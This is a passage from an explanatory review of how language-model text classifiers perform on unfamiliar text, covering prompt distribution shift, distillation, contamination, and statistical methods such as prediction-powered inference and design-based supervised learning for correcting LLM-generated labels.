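Instead of using the largest models, many organisations train a smaller one on past requests from their own users, and new requests can then fall outside the domain it was trained on. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with OpenAI's models. They grouped the prompts by date, type of user and place, then trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one group and the answers OpenAI's models had given.

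To test a model on a new group, they compared its answers with those of a rival trained on prompts from that group. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. These are the averages over the three models:

| What changed | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons that the model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison but might still be almost as useful.

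The effect of time was small. Excluding ties, the model won 46% of comparisons, even though its rival had the advantage of training on prompts from the test period as well as all the earlier ones.

The results for types of user are harder to explain. The researchers grouped people by how early they had started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between sets of prompts was 0.61 for these groups, 0.54 for different dates and 0.05 for different places. Although the prompts of different user groups were the most alike, the models lost about as often between these groups as they did between places. Heavy users often reused the same template with small changes, so a rival trained on their prompts may have won because it had practised on near-copies of the test prompts. If so, the results would reflect repeated requests more than the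 ability to serve new people.

The study concerns open-ended answers, so its percentages can't be used as estimates for topic or sentiment labels. It does show that training on a narrow group can still do harm after broad pretraining, since all three models had been pretrained on huge amounts of general text before any training on WildChat prompts.

Another common way to reduce a model's computing needs is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report that the gap between student and teacher widens substantially on out-of-domain text. They argue that students learn shortcuts from the texts used for distillation and also copy the teacher's mistakes. A student that almost matches its teacher on familiar reviews may therefore do much worse than the teacher on forum posts.

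Their remedy is to have a language model paraphrase each training text several times, changing its style but not its meaning, and to compare the teacher's answers. If D is the average disagreement between those answers, the text gets the weight

weight = exp(−D/τ)

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls. A text on which the teacher always gives the same answer has a weight of 1. The method gave the best accuracy in 15 of 16 out-of-domain tests across four tasks, one of which was sentiment. It can't detect every bad lesson, however. A teacher that takes a sarcastic review literally in every paraphrase would be perfectly consistent, and the student would learn the error at full weight.

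### Does training on the web leave anything out of domain?

The idea of an unfamiliar domain may seem out of date for large language models, because they learn from so much of the web. Their training data includes reviews, tweets, court judgments and forum arguments, often in many languages. A text that resembles something in that data may not come from a new domain for the model at all. GPT-3.5's results on BOSS fit this view, since its accuracy varied much less between collections than T5-large's did.

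The argument is strongest for covariate shift, in which the texts change but the correct labels do not. A model trained on millions of tweets is unlikely to misclassify a text because of ordinary Twitter slang. The argument is much weaker for concept shift. A dataset's rule for what counts as "neutral" may be in an unpublished guide, or only in the annotators' habits. A model could not learn that rule from general text, however much it was trained on, and Klinger's results for "no emotion" are what one would expect if the models lacked such a rule.

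Most private chats, letters to companies and internal reports never appear on the web, and nobody can train a model on posts that people have not written yet. Yuan and colleagues say that the passage of time is the only confirmed distribution shift for large language models, because the contents of their training data are otherwise unknown. Models may also learn little about subjects that appear only rarely on the web.

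Under Kannangara and Dutta's strict definition, a text is out of distribution only if it comes from a different distribution from all the data the model was trained on, at any stage. Outsiders can't check this when a developer keeps its training data secret. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) deals with this problem by assuming that its two test sets are out of distribution for the models.

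Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a more serious difficulty because a high score may then reflect memorisation. The sentiment datasets in BOSS were publicly available with their labels before GPT-3.5's release. Training data can also include labelled reviews without including the datasets themselves, because the star rating used as the label normally appears next to the review on the original page.

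A rough calculation shows how much memory would be needed to explain GPT-3.5's lead. Let c be the share of test items that it had memorised with their labels, and a its accuracy on the rest. Then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If GPT-3.5 were no better than T5-large on texts it had not memorised, it would have had to memorise 8% of the film sentences, 37% of the tweets and 51% of DynaSent to reach its measured accuracy. Contamination could easily explain its small lead on the film sentences. It is less likely to explain all of the lead on DynaSent, though it may have contributed. GPT-3.5 also mislabelled 14% of the Amazon reviews, so it can't have memorised all of their labels, even though the ratings appear beside the reviews.

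A model can also seem to understand a kind of text when it has only memorised particular examples. Seegmiller and Preum cite a study in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% when passages had changed naturally from the versions in the pretraining data. That figure is a worst case from a different task, but it shows why a good score on old public text is weak evidence of how a model will handle new text. The evidence from newer text is mixed. In Davoudi and colleagues' tests, models recognised who wrote tweets equally well whether the tweets were posted before or after the training cutoff, but the models in the Korean study had trouble defining new words.

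None of these comparisons include the strongest models of late 2026. The only OpenAI models in BOSS were GPT-3.5 and a close predecessor, and the largest models in Klinger's tests were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-120b. Current models may lose much less accuracy on unfamiliar text than these older models did, particularly if given the labelling rule, but high scores on public datasets wouldn't be enough to show that the problem has gone away.

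## Testing and correcting a tool on new text

Public test scores aren't enough to determine how well a tool will work on a particular forum, so anyone who relies on the results has to test the tool on a sample of their own texts. What the test should measure depends on how they plan to use the labels.

### Labels, shares and conclusions

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) distinguishes validity from reliability. A measurement is valid if it captures the concept its user wants to measure, and reliable if different people get the same result by following the same rules. Counting posts that contain the word "tax" is perfectly reliable, but it may be a poor way to measure complaints about tax.

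A tool can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A company that answers every complaint needs the right label on each message. A researcher tracking the mood of a forum needs the right share of negative posts, even if some labels are wrong. A researcher comparing two groups needs a tool whose errors don't create or hide a difference between them.

Suppose a forum has 500 posts by men and 500 by women, and 50 posts in each group are negative. A tool misses 20 of the women's negative posts and wrongly labels 20 of the men's other posts negative. It has labelled 96% of the posts correctly, and its estimate that 10% of all posts are negative is right. But it labels 70 of the men's posts and 30 of the women's as negative, so a researcher would conclude that men's posts are more than twice as likely to be negative.

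Less accurate labels can lead to a more accurate estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate how much a drug raises the risk of side effects. The true effect was 1.0. Labels that were wrong at random 15% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels with about 94% accuracy, which missed side effects mainly in one of the two patient groups, gave 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true effect. Random errors shrink the estimated difference between groups, while systematic errors can shrink or exaggerate it.

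### A test on one's own texts

The test starts with a codebook, which gives a written rule for each label. For sentiment, it should state whether the label records the writer's feeling, an opinion about a target or something else, and how to handle mixed and unclear posts. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook for deciding whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among three people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent language models also agreed better with people, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. Because the researchers did the human labelling themselves and relabelled the same 100 texts, other users may get a smaller gain.

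The next step is to draw posts at random from every source and period the study covers. Users can draw extra posts from a small forum to test the tool properly there, but must then give each post from that forum less weight in overall results. If a forum with 10% of all posts supplies half of the sample, each post from elsewhere should count nine times as much as one from the forum.

At least two people should then label the sample independently, without seeing the tool's labels, which might influence them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning*, followed a similar procedure with YouTube comments on science videos. Three annotators sorted comments by whether the writer shared, explored or integrated knowledge, or did none of these. Their agreement on the first 1,000 comments was a kappa of 0.67. They discussed their disagreements and added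 rules for borderline cases to the codebook before labelling new comments. Agreement on the main dataset reached 0.79.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on comments from held-out videos, so it could not benefit from having trained on part of the same discussion. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 on the science videos and above 0.70 on channels about medicine, programming, languages and music, with higher scores for the first two.

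The size of the sample limits what a test can show. If a tool labels 80% of 200 random posts correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.055

The true accuracy could therefore easily be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

The user should compare accuracy across sources, dates, language varieties and any groups the study will compare, although results for subgroups are less precise. With 50 posts from one subgroup, the margin is about ±11 points, so a small test can detect a severe failure in a subgroup but not a moderate one. Rare labels cause the same problem. If only 20 of the 200 posts are negative and the tool finds 16 of them, its recall is 80%, give or take about 18 points.

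Anyone who uses labelled posts to choose a tool or improve a prompt needs a separate set for the final test. Otherwise the score will be too high, because the user has picked the version that happened to suit those posts.

### Correcting a share

When a tool's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct its estimate of how common a label is. If p is the true share of negative posts, then

reported share = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

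and therefore

p = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The tool in the earlier label-shift example had a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. If it labels 17% of posts negative, the corrected share of negative posts is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

The correction fails if the error rates were measured on a different kind of text. Suppose the true share on a new forum is also 10%, but unfamiliar slang raises the false-positive rate to 0.15. The tool reports 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90, or 21.5%. Correcting this with the old rates gives (0.215 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 16.4%, which looks more trustworthy than the raw figure but is still far too high. With the new false-positive rate, the formula gives the correct 10%, so users have to measure error rates on the new text.

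The correction can still be imprecise. If the tool's error rates are estimated from 200 labelled posts, 20 of them negative, the corrected share of 10% has a margin of error of about ±6 points. Counting the negative posts among those 200 gives a smaller margin, ±4.2 points. The user would then get a more precise estimate by ignoring the tool, unless a more efficient method can combine its labels with people's.

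### Prediction-powered inference

The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) estimates a tool's average error on a random labelled sample and subtracts that error from the tool's result on a much larger unlabelled set. For example, a user could apply it to 200 labelled posts and 10,000 unlabelled ones from the same forum.

1. Run the tool on the 10,000 unlabelled posts. It labels 19% negative.
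2. Count the negative labels that people gave the 200 posts. There are 20, or 10%.
3. Run the tool on the same 200 posts. It labels 34 negative, or 17%, finding 16 of the 20 negative posts and wrongly adding 18 others.
4. Subtract the people's share from the tool's share. The tool overestimates by 7 points.
5. Subtract this error from the result for the unlabelled posts: 19% − 7% = 12%.

The answer is higher than the 10% in the labelled sample because the tool labels a larger share of posts negative across the whole forum than in the sample. This suggests that the sample happened to contain too few negative posts.

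For n labelled and N unlabelled posts, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the tool's errors / n + variance of the tool's labels / N)

where an error is the tool's label minus the person's, with negative counted as 1 and everything else as 0. In this example the margin is ±4.6 points, slightly wider than with the 200 labels alone. The tool makes 22 mistakes on the 200 posts, so its errors vary more from post to post than the correct labels do.

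*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much the tool counts:

estimate = people's share + λ × (tool's share of unlabelled posts − tool's share of labelled posts)

Ordinary prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the tool. The improved method uses the value that should give the narrowest margin of error, which is about 0.4 here.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin |
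|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 19% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 12% | ±4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.4 | 10.8% | ±3.5 points |

The tool alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but the formula for that margin leaves out the tool's mistakes. The best method reduces the margin by less than a point compared with human labels alone. The tool helps more when the label is common. If half of all posts were negative and the tool had the same error rates, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would reduce the margin from ±6.9 to ±5.4 points.

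*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The labelled and unlabelled texts must come from the same population, so labels from last year's posts or another forum are unsuitable. The tool must not have been trained on the labelled texts, because its errors on them would then be unusually small and the margin of error too narrow. Using those texts to refine a prompt can cause the same problem.

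### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to relate a text's label to other facts about the text, such as its author's party. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for this purpose. The researcher sets the probability, π, that each text goes to a human expert, so π is known. It may vary between texts but must never be zero.

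1. Send texts to the experts at random according to π, and run the tool on the whole collection.
2. Divide the collection into several groups, such as five.
3. For each group, use the expert-labelled texts in the other groups to train a simple model that predicts the expert's label from the tool's label and other known facts. Call its prediction g.
4. Give every text in the group a corrected value. For a text without an expert label, this is just g. For a text with an expert label Y, it is g + (Y − g)/π.
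5. Use the corrected values instead of labels in the final analysis, whether that is an average or a regression.

With 200 expert labels for 10,000 posts, π is 0.02, so step 4 multiplies each expert correction by 50. In the forum example, people agreed with 16 of the tool's 34 negative labels, so g for a post the tool labels negative is about 0.47. If an expert confirms that the post is negative, its corrected value is 0.47 + 0.53 × 50, or about 27. If the expert disagrees, the value is about −23. These values are meaningless for a single post, but each labelled post represents 50 similar ones. On average, the corrections cancel any bias in g, however poor the tool or the prediction model is.

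Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, most with about 500 texts, using labels from flan-ul2, an open model from 2023. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in each category's estimated share, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model alone | 100 expert labels alone | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
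| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Figurative language | 64% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the error in its estimated share. Without correction, its estimate was closest to the true share on emotion, even though it was less accurate there than on misinformation. But its 95% intervals for emotion contained the true share only 67% of the time, so a researcher could not have known how far to trust the estimate. With design-based supervised learning, the intervals contained the true share between 94% and 96% of the time on all four tasks. For toxicity, where the model was little better than guessing, the method hardly improved on using the expert labels alone.

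Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four datasets, including the Amazon product reviews. They estimated regression coefficients with labels from BERT and three large language models. On average, both methods came closer than the expert labels alone to the result from labelling every text. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

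Free software for both methods includes the packages ppi_py and dsl, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates. Design-based supervised learning assumes that the whole collection is available when labelling begins, so someone following a live forum has to keep labelling random samples of new posts.

### How often labels lead to wrong conclusions

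Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, ran the largest test of how labelling errors affect conclusions. They collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science, including stance, topic and ideology, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels and people's labels led to different results on whether the difference was statistically significant, or on its direction.

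The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. Each figure averages the error rate for cases where people's labels showed no difference and the rate for cases where they showed one. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where people's labels showed none. Where people's labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's showed none 32% of the time and the opposite difference 4% of the time. Random labels would have had an average error rate of 53%.

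The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the variation that the researchers could explain, while the prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1%. Prompt wording can still matter, because the analysis had already adjusted for the accuracy of the labels, which a better prompt can improve. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

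The 31% figure warrants some caution because a result that moves from just inside the 5% significance threshold to just outside it counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the threshold, though they were also common far from it. A second team of human annotators would also have changed some conclusions, but the study doesn't show how many. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models.

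When the researchers used only 100 human labels, they found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human labels with uncorrected labels from a model. The rate was lower largely because such a small sample rarely shows any significant difference, so it also misses many real ones. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

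Statistical correction had a similar drawback. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced the number of false differences, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected combination. On average, using only the human labels worked better than correcting the model's. This conflicts with the results of Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues, perhaps because the latter measured how accurate the estimates were, while Baumann and colleagues counted significant results. A user can calculate both the human-only and the corrected estimates, but should decide in advance which to report.

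### Newer models and replications

The models Baumann and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are far behind the best models of late 2026. Later studies have tested somewhat newer ones. Yang and Wang replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. In one, a trial of a reading programme, every model's essay scores showed a benefit, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. In the other, a study of Russian state television, the human labels had shown that reports credited officials with good economic news more often than they blamed officials for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

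In the reading trial, the model whose scores correlated best with human scores did not come closest to the original estimate. A user who picks a model by its average agreement with people may therefore get a poor estimate of a difference between groups.

Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic. They had three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the weakest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models disagreed with the students mostly on texts where the students disagreed with each other. Paid crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models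 did, so labels from inattentive people may be a worse standard than labels from a good model.

These results suggest that some apparent model errors are reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. They don't refute Baumann and colleagues, because a model can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make more mistakes about one group than another. The students had no training or practice, so they set a lower standard than a well-prepared team would.

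*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers publish their full procedure, then run it on the first suitable model that a developer releases afterwards, so they can't tune the prompt to that model. The paper reports tests of 11 set-ups on 20 models, using two questions where the right answer was no effect. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it produced none on the next model about 73% of the time. In a preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

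Their threshold for a false effect was low, however. In one task, a model judged which of two days each person had eaten less on, and it counted as a false effect if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of cases. With 100 pairs of days, random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so an effect produced by chance would fail to repeat on the next model about 69% of the time. The result therefore shows mainly that flukes seldom repeat. Repeating a test on another model helps protect against a researcher who reports only the flukes, but it offers less protection against a bias that successive models share.

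### Adapting the tool or letting it abstain

If a tool does badly in the test, the best remedy depends on the cause. Labeled examples from the new collection help most when the tool's category boundaries differ from the user's. Continued pretraining is meant for unfamiliar language. Abstention, or leaving doubtful posts unlabeled, suits posts that don't contain enough information for anyone to be sure of the label.

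A few labeled tweets about a target can be enough to train a simple classifier. Sen and colleagues trained theirs on 195 tweets per politician because that was the smallest number with which it beat the best ready-made tool. But on four sets of tweets about Trump, their classifier had an average macro-F1 of 0.39, the same as DSSD, a tool designed to detect stance toward him. A small custom classifier is therefore most useful when no tool exists for the target.

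With prompted models, target labels can help a user choose a model and find unclear instructions. In Baumann and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, choosing the best one on a labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points. Clearer instructions may help more. With Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook, several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

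In continued pretraining, developers train a network to predict words in unlabelled text from the new collection, as in its original training, before they fine-tune it on labelled examples. As with structural correspondence learning, the network can learn that an unfamiliar word behaves like a familiar one, but not where annotators draw the line between neutral and negative. Glorot and colleagues' network trained on unlabelled reviews was an early version of the idea, and it cut errors on new products by almost a third. Current models have already learned from huge amounts of web text, so they probably gain less, except on private or highly specialised language. Users of commercial models often can't do this training.

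Abstention needs a signal of doubt. It can be a low probability from the classifier, as in the "Mix" rule for parliamentary speeches, which slightly raised the score on the rest. Nakamura and colleagues instead use disagreement between models. If a share q of the models choose a label, they calculate

disagreement = 2q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the tasks where people agreed best, average disagreement was 0.08 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.25 for texts that divided them. People can then review the texts that divide the models, which is a good way to find gaps in a codebook.

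Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead, because dropping those texts could bias an estimated share. Suppose the models disagree strongly on 100 of 1,000 posts and label 150 of the other 900 negative. The negative share is then between 15%, if none of the doubtful posts is negative, and 25%, if all of them are. This range assumes that the other 900 labels are right, but models can agree on a wrong answer, for example by all taking the same sarcastic post literally. People should therefore also check a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.
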